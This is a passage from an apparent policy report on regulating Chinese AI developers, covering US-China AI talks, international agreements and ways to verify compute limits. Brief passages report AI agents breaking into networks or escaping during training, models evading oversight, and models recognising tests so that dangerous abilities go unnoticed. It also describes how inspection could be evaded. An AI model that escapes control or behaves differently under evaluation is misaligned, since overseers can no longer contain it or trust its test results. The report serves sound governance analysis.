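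The Commission would then have to rely on its control over access to the European market. It could order the model withdrawn and put pressure on the European companies that distribute it. Moonshot could lose customers it wants, especially if it is preparing to sell shares to international investors. But a withdrawal order would not remove copies that people had already downloaded. Under the Commission's guidelines, if Moonshot's licence clearly excluded Europe, a European company that built the model into a product and sold it there could become responsible as the provider. Even a small software company could then have to account for training it had no part in.

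### Italy's order and bans on government devices

Privacy law reached DeepSeek before the AI Act did. In January 2025 Italy's data protection authority asked the company what personal data it collected and where it stored the data. DeepSeek replied that it did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to it. On 30 January the authority ordered the company to stop processing Italian users' data. The app had already disappeared from the Italian app stores, but anyone in Italy could still download the weights and run the model.

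In a second Italian case, the competition authority opened an investigation in June 2025 because it thought DeepSeek did not warn users clearly enough that the chatbot could invent facts. After negotiations, DeepSeek promised clearer warnings, and the authority closed the case in January 2026 without a fine. DeepSeek had at first denied that European law applied to it, but within a year it changed its product for a European regulator. The change required little of DeepSeek, however, so it is weak evidence that the company would delay a model at a regulator's request.

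Regulators can also act through the app stores, since Apple and Google have far more to lose in Europe than DeepSeek does. In June 2025 Berlin's data protection commissioner reported the DeepSeek app to both companies as illegal content, arguing that it sent Germans' data to China without adequate protection.

Many governments have restricted use only by their own employees. Australia and Taiwan banned DeepSeek from government devices in early 2025, the Czech Republic barred it from public administration that July, and Texas and several other American states have similar bans. The bans keep official conversations away from the Chinese authorities with little disruption, but they do not affect private users. If an agency runs the model on its own machines, the remaining concerns are hidden flaws, poor safeguards and political bias.

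### Do controls push developers towards Beijing?

Charles Sun argues that chip controls make Chinese companies more dependent on the state, citing local subsidies for computing power. Beijing's Yizhuang development zone repays 40% of a company's computing costs if it uses domestic chips and 30% otherwise. Engineers then adapt their software to the domestic chips, which makes it hard to switch to others. Companies that need state support look for any way to improve their models, including distillation, and Washington responds with more controls.

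Sun accepts that the cycle works only while domestic chips are good enough to train competitive models, and that controls have raised Chinese costs and preserved part of the American lead. He therefore argues mainly against relying on controls alone.

The experience with the H200 supports only part of this argument. If American restrictions were the main cause of companies' dependence on the state, relaxing them should have reduced it. Instead, Beijing limited imports and told companies which chips they could have. The Chinese government evidently wants this dependence for its own reasons, and American policy can speed it up or slow it down but probably cannot end it. Nvidia's argument for selling, that keeping American chipmakers out helps Huawei, has the same weakness, because Beijing protects Huawei either way.

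The case for the controls is that computing power is the one input in which America has a large lead. John Moolenaar, who chairs the House committee on China, said the November rule would help protect "America's lead in the AI race" (Select Committee on the CCP's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026)). A developer with fewer chips can run fewer experiments and serve fewer customers, even if it eventually trains a good model. The controls also give Washington something to trade. Under a truce agreed in 2025, it held off new technology restrictions in return for Chinese critical minerals.

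This second argument is sound, but the US government has used its bargaining power to seek minerals and money rather than safety. The published conditions for H200 licences cover American supply, the buyer's customers and the US government's share of the revenue. None requires a Chinese developer to test its models for severe risks or show anyone the results.

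## International agreements and bodies that include China

China has signed several international statements on AI safety since 2023, but none of them requires a Chinese developer to test a model, report an accident or delay a release. The signatories are governments, and most of the texts have no legal force. Even a binding treaty would affect Alibaba or Moonshot only after the Chinese government turned it into domestic rules.

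The most practical idea so far is a channel for China and the United States to warn each other about AI incidents. In direct talks in September 2026, the two governments agreed to set it up, but by early December there was no public sign that it was working.

| Text or body | China | United States | What it asks of its members |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration, November 2023 | Signed | Signed | Study frontier risks together |
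| Seoul ministerial statement, May 2024 | Attended, did not sign | Signed | Work towards shared thresholds for severe risks |
| Biden-Xi statement, November 2024 | Agreed | Agreed | Keep decisions to use nuclear weapons under human control |
| Network of AI safety institutes, November 2024 | Not a member | Founding member | Compare testing methods |
| Paris summit statement, February 2025 | Signed | Did not sign | Pursue open, inclusive and sustainable AI |
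| UN scientific panel and dialogue, August 2025 | Supports them | Voted against the panel's membership | Discuss an annual scientific report |
| WAICO, July 2026 | Founder and host | Not a member | Cooperate on AI development and governance |

### From Bletchley to Paris

Britain invited China to the first AI Safety Summit, at Bletchley Park in November 2023. There, 28 countries, including China, and the European Union signed a declaration warning that frontier models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm". The declaration gives developers a particularly strong responsibility for safety, including through testing, but it doesn't specify any tests or appoint anyone to check that developers do them. On the second day, a smaller group of governments and companies agreed that governments should help test new models before release. China was not part of that agreement, which is much closer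 than the declaration to what UK AISI does today.

At the Seoul summit in May 2024, ministers from 27 countries and the EU agreed to work on common thresholds for severe risks, such as a model that helps somebody make a chemical weapon or evades human oversight. Chinese officials attended the ministers' meeting but did not sign the agreement. Z.ai, a Chinese start-up, signed the summit's separate company commitments on severe risks.

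The positions were reversed at the Paris summit in February 2025, when China signed the statement on inclusive and sustainable AI along with dozens of other countries, while the United States and Britain refused. The British government complained that the text did not explain how global governance would work in practice or deal adequately with national security. The criticism was fair, because the statement describes no dangerous capabilities or tests for them. Signing it required very little of China, and the list of signatories is poor evidence of which governments take severe risks seriously.

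### Testing institutes and the United Nations

Nine countries and the EU launched an international network of AI safety institutes in San Francisco in November 2024. The members compare testing methods and run joint exercises, but they cannot give orders to companies. China is not a member. CnAISDA, its counterpart to these institutes, would be the obvious candidate to join, though it had no testers of its own in 2025.

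China's absence from the network matters less for access to testing methods, because institutes publish many of them. Shanghai AI Laboratory already uses UK AISI's testing software. But some of the best tests are private, and institutes will share those only with people they trust. Chinese testers have few chances to earn that trust from outside the network.

China has the same standing as other countries in the United Nations' work on AI. In August 2025 the General Assembly created a scientific panel on AI and an annual Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The panel has 40 members, who serve in a personal capacity, and no more than two may have the same nationality. Its annual summary of the evidence may not prescribe policy and does not cover military AI. Governments discuss the results at the dialogue. Neither the panel nor the dialogue can inspect a laboratory or demand documents from a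 developer.

The United States voted against the panel's membership in February 2026 and rejects UN control over AI, while China wants the UN to have the central role. Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* notes that China wants rules based on broad consensus rather than rules set by a small group of countries. This position is popular with governments that have no frontier developers. It also suits China, because a body that needs broad consensus is unlikely to impose strict limits on anyone.

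### WAICO

China's premier, Li Qiang, proposed the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) in July 2025. It launched a year later in Shanghai, where it is based, with 29 founding members. At the time of the proposal, officials described three purposes: closer cooperation on innovation, help for developing countries that lack computing power and skills, and better alignment of national rules and technical standards.

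WAICO has no publicly known power to inspect models or to license or fine developers. International organisations normally act through their member governments, so a WAICO decision would constrain DeepSeek only if a Chinese regulator enforced it. Because China founded and hosts WAICO, it probably has more influence over the organisation than the organisation has over Chinese companies.

WAICO could still matter if its members adopt Chinese testing and labelling standards. Chinese companies would then find it easier to sell in those countries, and the standards might eventually include tests for severe risks. But WAICO's 29 countries are only about 15% of the UN's membership, and they do not include the United States, where most frontier developers are. WAICO may be useful for training officials and sharing models, but it cannot settle how fast the leading developers should proceed.

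### The Geneva meeting and the nuclear statement

American and Chinese officials held their first formal talks on AI in Geneva on 14 May 2024. Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping had agreed to hold them when they met near San Francisco the previous November. The White House National Security Council and the State Department led the American side. The Chinese foreign ministry's department for North America led the Chinese side, with support from the science ministry, the economic planning agency, CAC and MIIT.

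*In first AI dialogue, US cites 'misuse' of AI by China* (Keaten and Chan, 2024) reports that the Americans raised the misuse of AI by China and others, while Beijing protested against American "restrictions and pressure". Both sides called the talks constructive. But four people who were there told the Los Angeles Times that the Chinese delegation had dismissed worries about runaway AI as academic and quickly turned to export controls (*Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk*, 2026). The newspaper's account is more informative than the official statements, though it does not name its sources.

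Six months later, in Lima, Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should keep control over decisions to use nuclear weapons. The Los Angeles Times describes this too broadly as an agreement to keep AI out of nuclear command and control. The statement does not mention software that analyses satellite images or warns of an incoming attack, although a false warning from such software could lead a human to make a terrible decision.

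Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University thinks a total ban on AI in nuclear command systems is unrealistic, according to AI Safety in China's *China-US launch AI dialogue*. He proposes extending the statement to Britain, France and Russia, and adding detailed procedures for assessing the risks. The statement is a useful principle, but it places no duty on companies, and without such procedures neither China nor the United States can show that it has complied.

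The two governments did not formally discuss AI risks again for about two years. Biden's national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, says he urged the incoming Trump team to continue the talks but that they did not seem interested. Interest revived in the spring of 2026 after Anthropic announced Mythos, whose ability to break into computer systems alarmed officials in both governments.

### Three summits in 2026

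#### Beijing in May

President Trump visited China from 13 to 15 May. The Chinese foreign ministry then announced that the two leaders had agreed their governments would start a dialogue on AI. The White House made no formal announcement at first, and the two sides gave different impressions of what they wanted to discuss.

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the aim was to keep powerful models away from "non-state actors", such as criminals and terrorists. Before the summit, China's ambassador in Washington, Xie Feng, had called for both countries to "check brakes before setting off", which suggests a wider discussion of safety. Trump told Fox News he wanted some guardrails but said they were hard to add while the two countries were competing, according to Geopolitechs' transcript.

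Bessent expected talks within four to eight weeks, but they began about four months after the summit, on 20 September, at JPMorgan Chase's headquarters in New York. Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng led them, according to China's National Business Daily (2026). The American side proposed that the two countries alert each other to AI incidents that threatened national security, the Ukrainian news site LB.ua (2026) reported.

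Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reports that China's commerce ministry called this the first AI dialogue "under the China-US economic and trade consultation mechanism". Officials had already met in Geneva, but that meeting was between diplomats and security officials. The new dialogue moved AI to the agenda of trade negotiators.

#### Washington in September

Trump and Xi confirmed the results in Washington a few days later. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), an article on ChinaTechNews.com, quotes both governments' texts, which are nearly the same.

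| Point | White House | Chinese government |
|---|---|---|
| Name | U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-U.S. AI Dialogue |
| Status | The two countries "established" it | They agreed "on the establishment of" it |
| Next exchange | "By November 2026" | "In November 2026" |
| Channel | For "SI incidents" | For "AI incidents" |

"Super intelligence" is Trump's name for AI in general. The White House said both sides had agreed to use the term (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*), but the Chinese text does not use it. Elsewhere the term usually means AI far more capable than people, so a lawyer could argue that an "SI incident" excludes today's models, though Washington clearly does not intend that.

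More seriously, neither text defines an incident. Berkowitz notes that the governments have not explained which events would justify using the channel or what they would tell each other. The texts also don't mention companies, testing or limits on development. Separately, the two governments agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree* (2026).

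#### Shenzhen in November

Ahead of the next summit, Bessent said in a speech on 10 November that he expected the United States and China to exchange "best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release" (*US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026)). This would be the first time the talks had dealt directly with what a developer does before launching a model.

Trump and Xi met for about an hour in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xi called for closer coordination against AI risks and said AI must always remain under human control, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). They announced no agreement on testing.

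The next day Bessent told CNBC that the leaders had agreed that no major military operation should start without human involvement, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* found no such agreement in any written statement after the talks. Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* reports that the Chinese foreign ministry's account mentions human control of AI but no specific limits on military systems.

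Until Beijing confirms the Shenzhen understanding in writing, it is best treated as an American account of a conversation. If Bessent's account is accurate, the understanding goes further than the 2024 nuclear statement. It is also much vaguer, because the public account would fit both a commander who approves a whole operation and leaves each strike to software and one who must confirm every target. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council told VOA that without clear limits, commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on a machine's recommendations. Both countries had also declined to sign a non-binding declaration on military AI at a summit in Spain in February.

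#### The missing November session

The leaders' meeting was separate from the dialogue session that officials had promised for November. Taiwan's United Daily News reported in *中美人工智慧對話 登場* that both sides had confirmed the date as 27 November and were preparing the agenda through the trade talks. On 24 November, the Chinese magazine Caixin still described the session as due that month, in a caption to an opinion article.

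No public report confirms that the session took place. The governments may have met without announcing it, or they may have postponed it until after the leaders' next meeting, due in Miami on 14 and 15 December. The Chinese commerce ministry described the first session within days in September, so its silence makes a productive second session less likely, but not impossible.

There is just as little evidence that the incident channel works. Neither government has named the office that would send or receive an alert, and no public report describes a test or use of the channel. Bessent spoke on 10 November of an agreement to establish it, which suggests it was not yet operating.

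### Why progress is slow

#### Who would answer the telephone?

If an AI agent being trained by a Chinese company broke into an American hospital's network, the hospital might notice first, but only the company would know that its agent was responsible and that nobody had ordered an attack. The company would have to tell a Chinese authority, which would tell the Americans. Each step requires a person with the duty and the knowledge to act.

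Paul Triolo, a technology consultant, told VOA that the United States and China would first need domestic rules requiring major AI companies to report serious incidents. The two countries would then have to agree on a threshold for alerting each other and employ technical staff to run the channel (*US, China plan AI incident channel*). California already requires reports from large developers, but those reports go to the state. In China, the Interim Measures exempt work that a company has not offered to the public, so it is unclear which AI regulator, if any, Alibaba would have to tell about an agent that escaped during training.

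Authority is split on both sides. In China, a vice premier leads the talks, MOFCOM speaks about them, CAC regulates public services, MIIT steers the industry, and the security ministries deal with cyberattacks. Bessent leads the talks for Washington, but CAISI and the export controls belong to the Commerce Department, whose secretary, Howard Lutnick, has disagreed with Bessent about chips. Trade negotiators meet often and have good access to their leaders, an advantage over the Geneva arrangement, but a tariff dispute could now stop the AI talks as well. The trade truce expires on 10 January 2027, and Washington accuses Beijing of failing to ease rare earth supplies as promised, according to Sky News Arabia (2026).

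The agencies' expertise is also uneven. CAISI can run difficult cyber tests, while CAC's officials are used to judging whether a chatbot's answers are acceptable. Shanghai AI Laboratory and CAICT have people who could discuss loss of control with American testers, but neither regulates companies. If the governments sent only trade officials to the talks, those officials could agree on a procedure that nobody knew how to carry out.

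#### Chips and mistrust

Beijing has complained about chip controls since Geneva. Three days before the Shenzhen summit, Washington announced limits on remote access to chips, and the Chinese commerce ministry said it "firmly opposes" recent American restrictions (Global Times' *China, US maintain trade communication at all levels*). Chinese officials can ask why they should help make AI safer for a country that is trying to deny them the hardware, and the Americans can reply that they do not want to supply computing power for a rival's military. Neither argument justifies leaving an AI accident unreported, but both make officials less willing to share details.

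Sullivan believes that Chinese officials naturally see any American proposal to limit a capability as "a trap". Chinese scholars' writing offers some support for this. Cai Cuihong of Fudan University favours exchanges on incidents, testing methods and attempts to break safeguards, but says China would not accept "being folded passively" into frameworks that Washington designed alone. She also fears that safety could become a pretext for restricting open models and scientific exchange.

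American officials are also suspicious. The same day he announced the military understanding, Bessent said that American laboratories had to keep their lead because it was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks. The 2024 talks gave some Americans the impression that Beijing wanted to discuss chips and would use safety to raise the subject.

The mistrust may hinder cooperation on AI incidents less than cooperation on anything else. An accidental attack could hurt either country, and a government that stayed silent about one originating on its side would risk retaliation for something it had not intended. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University warns that one side could mistake a malfunctioning AI system for a deliberate attack. The risk is already real, since OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July and, according to the Australian government, into an Australian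 health data portal.

### The dispute over pacing

In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed a way to slow AI without an agreement with China. In his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, he called for outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordination between companies on how fast they develop AI, and eventually cooperation between governments. American companies would use part of their lead over China to make their models safer.

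How much time this buys depends on the size of the lead and the speed of both countries. If the lead is in months of normal American progress, and each country's pace is a fraction of the normal American pace, then:

months until China catches up = lead ÷ (Chinese pace − American pace)

If American developers slowed to half the Chinese pace and Chinese developers did not slow, a lead of six and a half months would last 6.5 ÷ (1 − 0.5), or 13 months. If Chinese developers also slowed to three-quarters of their original pace, because they had fewer new American models to learn from, the lead would last 6.5 ÷ (0.75 − 0.5), or 26 months. A lead of only four months, with no Chinese slowdown, would last eight months.

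A year at half speed could help people trying to make a model safe. But these figures assume that America uses up its whole lead, which Amodei does not want, and nobody can measure the lead precisely enough to know when to stop. Leading Chinese models also come out in bursts. If an American government planned on six months and then saw another release like Kimi K3, it would probably abandon the slowdown, even if safety researchers had not finished their work. Amodei's proposal works best as a short delay for a specific purpose, such as fixing a known weakness before release.

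#### Beijing's answer

The Chinese foreign ministry dismissed the proposal as "fearmongering". This is hard to defend as a judgement of the danger, because Chinese institutions have also warned that people could lose control of AI. TC260 did so in its framework, published two days after Amodei's essay. In May the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations, a think tank with close ties to the Chinese state, gave the same warning and cited Mythos as a sign of how quickly capabilities were advancing.

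Beijing has a much better objection to the terms. The slowdown would last only while America stays ahead, so China would gain nothing from it except safer American models, and Chinese progress would end it. Anthropic also supports the chip controls that help preserve America's lead. A Chinese official could accept every technical warning in Amodei's essay and still refuse to endorse a plan that assumes China will remain second.

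This objection does not justify inaction by China. Beijing could require its own developers to test for severe risks without accepting an American lead or slowing ordinary research. Xie's remark about checking the brakes suggests a similar approach. A country that is behind can also learn from the leader's accidents before its own models become as capable.

#### Trump's answer

Trump rejects global rules for a different reason. In May he argued that guardrails do not work well between competitors. Later, at the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen, he opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI, though he also said the technology needed careful watching.

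That worry is reasonable for rules that only one side follows. If American developers had to wait three months before each release and Chinese developers did not, the Americans would lose ground. The argument is weaker against limits that apply equally to both, because equal delays would leave their relative positions roughly unchanged, although it would be difficult to check that the other side was keeping its promise. The argument does not apply to an incident channel, because it would not slow either side down.

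Trump's claim that America leads "by a lot" also undermines his case, because the larger the lead, the more cautious America can be. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution thinks Trump's confidence has made it easier for him to approve the talks, according to The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*. Chan still considers an arms control treaty for AI "very, very unlikely" in the near future.

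Both governments can therefore reject a slowdown, one because it is behind and the other because it wants to stay ahead. Cai calls this a paradox in which each country seeks security through a technological advantage but makes both countries less secure. Her argument is convincing for cyberattacks and accidents, where the danger crosses borders, but less so for military power, where an advantage can still protect the country that has it.

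### What each kind of agreement would need from Chinese companies

How well an agreement between governments works depends on how much information and cooperation they can get from their companies. Binding limits would require far more of both than a hotline would.

| Agreement | What a Chinese developer would have to do | What Beijing would have to add | Likely resistance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incident hotline | Keep records of what its agents do and report serious accidents within hours | A reporting duty that covers internal work, and one office to receive reports | Fear of punishment, embarrassment or revealing secrets |
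| Shared testing practice | Run agreed tests for severe risks before release and keep the results | A required test standard and officials who understand it | Delay, cost and possible disclosure of weaknesses |
| Binding limits | Report large training runs, accept outside checks and stop at an agreed limit | A law with penalties, and permission for checks that foreigners can trust | Loss of competitive position and national security objections |

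A hotline would require Moonshot to notice that an agent had escaped, identify the systems it had reached and tell the authorities before someone mistook the accident for an attack. The company would not have to change how it trains Kimi or publish less. Companies will hesitate to report if the first call brings an investigation or closes their service, so Beijing might have to protect those that report promptly. Chan expects the channel to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an attack that shuts down a hospital. Triolo would also include an agent's unauthorised access to websites in either country, which would catch more accidents before they did real damage but produce more alerts.

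A hotline would do little to stop an attack by a criminal who has downloaded an open-weight model, because the developer can neither monitor nor recall the copy. It might still help the two governments establish that neither had ordered the attack.

Shared testing practices would do more to reduce that danger, because they apply before the weights are public. Gilad Abiri (2026), writing in Caixin, argues that the talks should next address what developers must do before they release a system. The two countries could agree on a list of dangerous capabilities and a minimum set of tests, and each could test its own companies' models. Moonshot would not have to give CAISI unpublished weights, and neither country would have to reveal its most sensitive test questions.

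An agreement on testing does not settle what developers must do with the results. If Kimi K4 proved good at helping with a biological weapon, Moonshot would have to find this out but could still release the weights. Publishing the result could even draw people who want such a weapon to the model. A useful agreement would also have to specify what happens after a bad result, at least for open-weight releases. The Chinese government could add tests for severe risks to its filing system without waiting for a treaty.

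Of the three, only binding limits would restrict what companies build. The governments could cap the compute in a training run, ban certain capabilities or require both countries' developers to pause once a model passed a threshold. A compute cap at 10²⁶ FLOP, the figure in California's law and China's draft export rules, would currently affect American companies much more than Chinese ones, since no Chinese training run with a published estimate comes close to it. Beijing might find such a cap attractive for this reason, and Washington would probably refuse it. A cap on capability would affect the two countries more evenly but would be harder to define, and a company could discover only after training a model that it had broken the rule.

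Any of these limits would need checks that other countries could trust, and neither government has shown willingness to let the other inspect its laboratories. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations thinks September's modest results may be close to the most the relationship can support. He is probably right about binding limits but too pessimistic about testing, which Bessent has publicly put on the agenda and several Chinese scholars want to discuss. The hotline is still the easiest measure to finish, and the two governments could begin by naming the office at each end.

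## How compliance by Chinese developers could be checked

An agreement between China and the United States might require developers to declare any training run above 10²⁶ FLOP in advance, and require testers to examine the model for severe risks before its release. The two governments are far from such an agreement and have yet to show that their incident channel works, but researchers have worked out much of how each country could check the other's compliance. Checking a declared run looks feasible after some years of engineering, though proving that nobody has carried out a secret one is much harder.

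No Chinese training run with a published compute estimate has reached 10²⁶ FLOP, so at first most declarations would come from American companies. American inspectors in China would mainly be looking for undeclared runs.

### Four things to prove

The idea of enforcing AI rules through computer chips took shape in 2023, when *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) proposed that software on AI chips should occasionally save a copy of the model's weights. Developers would keep records proving how their training had produced those weights, and governments would track chip sales so that nobody could build up a secret stock.

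Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, turn this into a list of claims to check. If Alibaba declared a large run, American inspectors would need to confirm that:

- Alibaba trained the model in the way and on the scale it declared;
- the model has the properties the agreement requires, such as a completed set of risk tests;
- Alibaba's known data centres did no other large training;
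- nobody in China has a large stock of chips elsewhere.

Chinese inspectors would check the same claims about OpenAI. Anyone trying to cheat would fake whichever claim was easiest to fake, so the agreement would be about as reliable as its least reliable check.

For Alibaba's run, the procedure might go like this:

1. Alibaba registers its data centres and AI chips. Inspectors count the chips and install cameras.
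2. Before training, Alibaba declares which chips it will use, for how long and for how many operations.
3. During training, it regularly saves the weights, along with the code and data it used since the last copy. Sensors record the data centre's power use and network traffic.
4. Inspectors choose random stretches of the run and repeat them on computers that both governments trust.
5. Testers examine the finished model before Alibaba releases it.
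6. Inspectors check that the registered chips had no time for a second large run, while intelligence agencies look for unregistered chips.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American group that wants to halt the development of AI far smarter than people, has published a much stricter draft. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) would ban training above 10²⁴ FLOP and monitor training between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP. It would also forbid anyone to keep more than the equivalent of 16 Nvidia H100 chips outside monitored sites. Sixteen H100s would take about five years to reach 10²⁴ FLOP, assuming 10¹⁵ operations a second per chip and 40% utilisation.

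A threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP would be far less intrusive. At the same speed, a group of fewer than about 7,900 chips could not reach it within a year, so inspectors would not need to inspect most universities and small companies.

### How the methods compare

| Method | What it detects | Access needed | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satellite images | Large data centres missing from the register | None | In use |
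| Power monitoring | Sites with a large, steady load | Utility records or espionage | Technically possible |
| Chip register | Chips that vanish between factory and data centre | Records of chipmakers, sellers and owners | Designed; public data give rough estimates |
| Data-centre inspection | Missing, extra or moved chips | Regular entry to the building | Possible now |
| Chips that record their own use | Undeclared or wrongly described work | Control of the chips' basic software | Early versions, not secure enough |
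| Network taps and power sensors | Work that does not fit the declaration | Devices attached to the equipment | Mostly designed |
| Re-running samples | A false account of the training | Saved weights, code and data, and a trusted computing site | Designed |
| Interviews and whistleblowing | Any violation that staff know about | Private contact with employees | Possible now, with uncertain results |

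### Checking a declared run

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) says inspectors could start counting chips and installing cameras immediately. It favors tracking chips over searching for the buildings that house them, because developers are learning to spread one training run over many sites. Inspectors could also verify a chip's rough location remotely by timing how quickly it responds to servers in known places. But anyone who extracted the chip's secret key could fake the response, so this method needs more secure chips than exist now.

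#### Hardware that records use

A chip could sign a certificate stating which code and data it used to produce a model. Nvidia and Huawei have developed or announced security features that could help with this, and UK AISI has used similar technology in a pilot with Anthropic. Baker and colleagues doubt that present chips would withstand a determined government, because individual researchers with little money have broken the protections of leading companies. Replacing four million insecure H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

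Inspectors could instead attach separate devices that both governments had examined. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) describes a system that records a time-stamped fingerprint of all the data entering and leaving a data centre. If inspectors later ask about a particular week, the developer has to show that its declared work matches the recorded traffic. Changing the data would change the fingerprint, so the developer can't easily falsify its account later.

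Power sensors are simpler but less precise. In a year, a data centre with 100,000 chips could perform:

100,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × (3.15 × 10⁷) ≈ 1.3 × 10²⁷ FLOP

That is enough for about 13 runs at the threshold, so an 8% error in inspectors' estimate of the year's work could hide a whole undeclared run. Sensors are therefore a poor way to confirm that a very large data centre made no undeclared runs, unless inspectors also have detailed records of what its chips were doing.

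#### Re-running samples

To check the records, inspectors load a saved copy of the weights, repeat the next stretch of training and see whether they get nearly the same result as the developer. They need to repeat only a small part of the run. Suppose that Alibaba divided its training into 10,000 stretches and falsified 1% of them. If inspectors repeated 300 at random, and every false record failed the check, their chance of finding at least one would be:

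1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 95%

Repeating 3% of a 10²⁶ FLOP run would still occupy 1,000 chips for almost three months. A developer might also be able to construct false records that pass however large the sample is. Researchers have designed further tests for such forgeries, but nobody has shown that these tests would catch forgeries made by a government.

The inspectors' computers would hold some of the developer's most valuable secrets. Baker and colleagues suggest a site where the inspectors supply and guard the computers, and the inspected country controls everything that leaves the building. The inspectors might leave with only a "pass" or "fail" result. The two countries would first have to build such a site.

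#### Testing before release

The same site could run the risk tests without showing Alibaba the questions or giving the testers a copy of the weights. But the results would be less certain than a count of chips, because models can recognise when they are being tested. The latest *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) warns that a dangerous ability could therefore go unnoticed before release.

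Inspectors must also know that the released model is the one they tested. This is easy for open weights, because anyone can calculate a fingerprint of the published file and compare it with that of the tested file. A closed model on a company's own servers would need continued monitoring.

#### Interviews and whistleblowers

Developing a large model involves many people who could report a violation. OpenAI listed 287 contributors to GPT-4, and Google 1,254 for its Gemini models. Baker and colleagues propose letting employees see some of their employer's declarations in confidence, meet inspectors regularly in person and receive rewards for reporting violations. Such programmes need no new technology and can expose any kind of cheating, including tampering with sensors. They might fail if only a small group of carefully chosen staff took part in the cheating, and if AI did more of the engineering,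 fewer people would know what happened.

### Finding a run that nobody declared

The time needed to reach the threshold depends on the number of chips:

days = 10²⁶ ÷ (chips × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 86,400)

| H100-class chips | Time to reach 10²⁶ FLOP | Power | How easy the site is to find |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 29 days | About 100 megawatts | Easy, and difficult to hide |
| 10,000 | 290 days | About 10 megawatts | Usually possible unless someone hides it |
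| 1,000 | Almost 8 years | About 1 megawatt | Hard to tell from an ordinary commercial building |

The power figures are based on *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026), which estimates that 10,000 chips draw 10 megawatts. A developer who uses a tenth of the chips needs ten times as long, so the total energy stays at about 70 million kilowatt-hours, but the site is much less conspicuous because it draws a tenth of the power.

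Cooling equipment can make a large data centre recognisable in satellite images. A building for 10,000 chips needs only about 2,000 square metres but has rows of cooling towers, which are rare on buildings of that size. A building for 1,000 chips can use the sort of air-cooled machines found on hospitals and supermarkets. A program that searches satellite images for data centres found every site above 10 megawatts in its sample but missed all four smaller ones. This was a single small test, and intelligence agencies may do better.

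Electricity records have similar limits. Data centres draw a steady load day and night, but so do some factories and cold stores. A 2023 estimate put the number of data centres above 10 megawatts worldwide at between 335 and 1,325, few enough to examine one by one. But millions of ordinary businesses draw a tenth of a megawatt, so a data centre of that size would be harder to pick out.

Koopmanschap and Barten do not think anyone could rule out a hidden site with 10,000 or even 100,000 chips, though the larger would be hard to conceal. Putting a site underground or under water would hide it from satellites but require specialised contractors, any of whom might reveal it. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) adds that customs data could reveal purchases of key equipment.

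Inspectors would also have to arrive quickly. If arranging a visit took a month, a training run on 100,000 chips could be over before they arrived, and the developer could already have copied the weights. If the developer used 10,000 chips instead, inspectors would have most of a year, but they might never find the building that housed the chips.

#### How complete the register must be

Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's approximately 20.2 million advanced AI chips to the companies that own them. It attributes another 1.12 million to China without naming an owner. If a register missed 1% of those 1.12 million, it would leave out about 11,000 chips, enough to reach the threshold in under nine months.

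The threshold will also become less useful. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that better methods cut the computation needed for a given capability to a third each year. At that rate, after two years a developer could get the result of a 10²⁶ FLOP run with about 1.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Ten thousand chips could do that in 32 days, and 1,000 chips, drawing only about a megawatt, could do it in less than 11 months. Negotiators would have to lower the threshold regularly, and each reduction would bring smaller sites under inspection.

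Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight proposals for AI agreements and found that they pay more attention to monitoring known chips than to finding hidden ones. Washington and Beijing's trust in the checks would probably depend mainly on the hidden chips, though researchers have good reason to start with known chips, which are easier to monitor.

### What is harder in China

The usual plan for a chip register relies on records from a few companies outside China. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all advanced AI processors, three companies make the high-bandwidth memory, and the Dutch company ASML makes the most advanced lithography machines. These records could be used to count Nvidia chips, but not the Huawei chips made in Chinese factories. An inspector who counted the silicon wafers entering one of those factories would still need to know what share of the finished chips worked.

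If Chinese factories made 500,000 AI chips a year and the outside estimate were 10% too low, about 50,000 chips would be missing from the register. DeepSeek's founder told investors that it takes four Huawei chips to match one of Nvidia's. At that ratio, the missing chips would match 12,500 Nvidia chips and could reach the threshold in less than eight months. Weaker chips do help inspectors in one way, because a hidden site would need more of them and probably more electricity.

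Inspecting Alibaba's data centres in China would not detect a training run on rented chips in Malaysia, so Malaysia and other host countries would have to join the agreement or require their data centres to report. America's November chip rule requires suppliers to gather information about their customers, which could help inspectors, but Beijing opposes the rule and is unlikely to want a treaty based on it.

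China also has far too many frontier developers for inspectors to monitor through one or two offices. Several companies could each train part of a system and stay below the threshold, or a state laboratory could pool their chips. Monitoring would be easier for start-ups that depend on rented computers, because inspectors could examine the records of a few cloud companies instead of visiting every customer.

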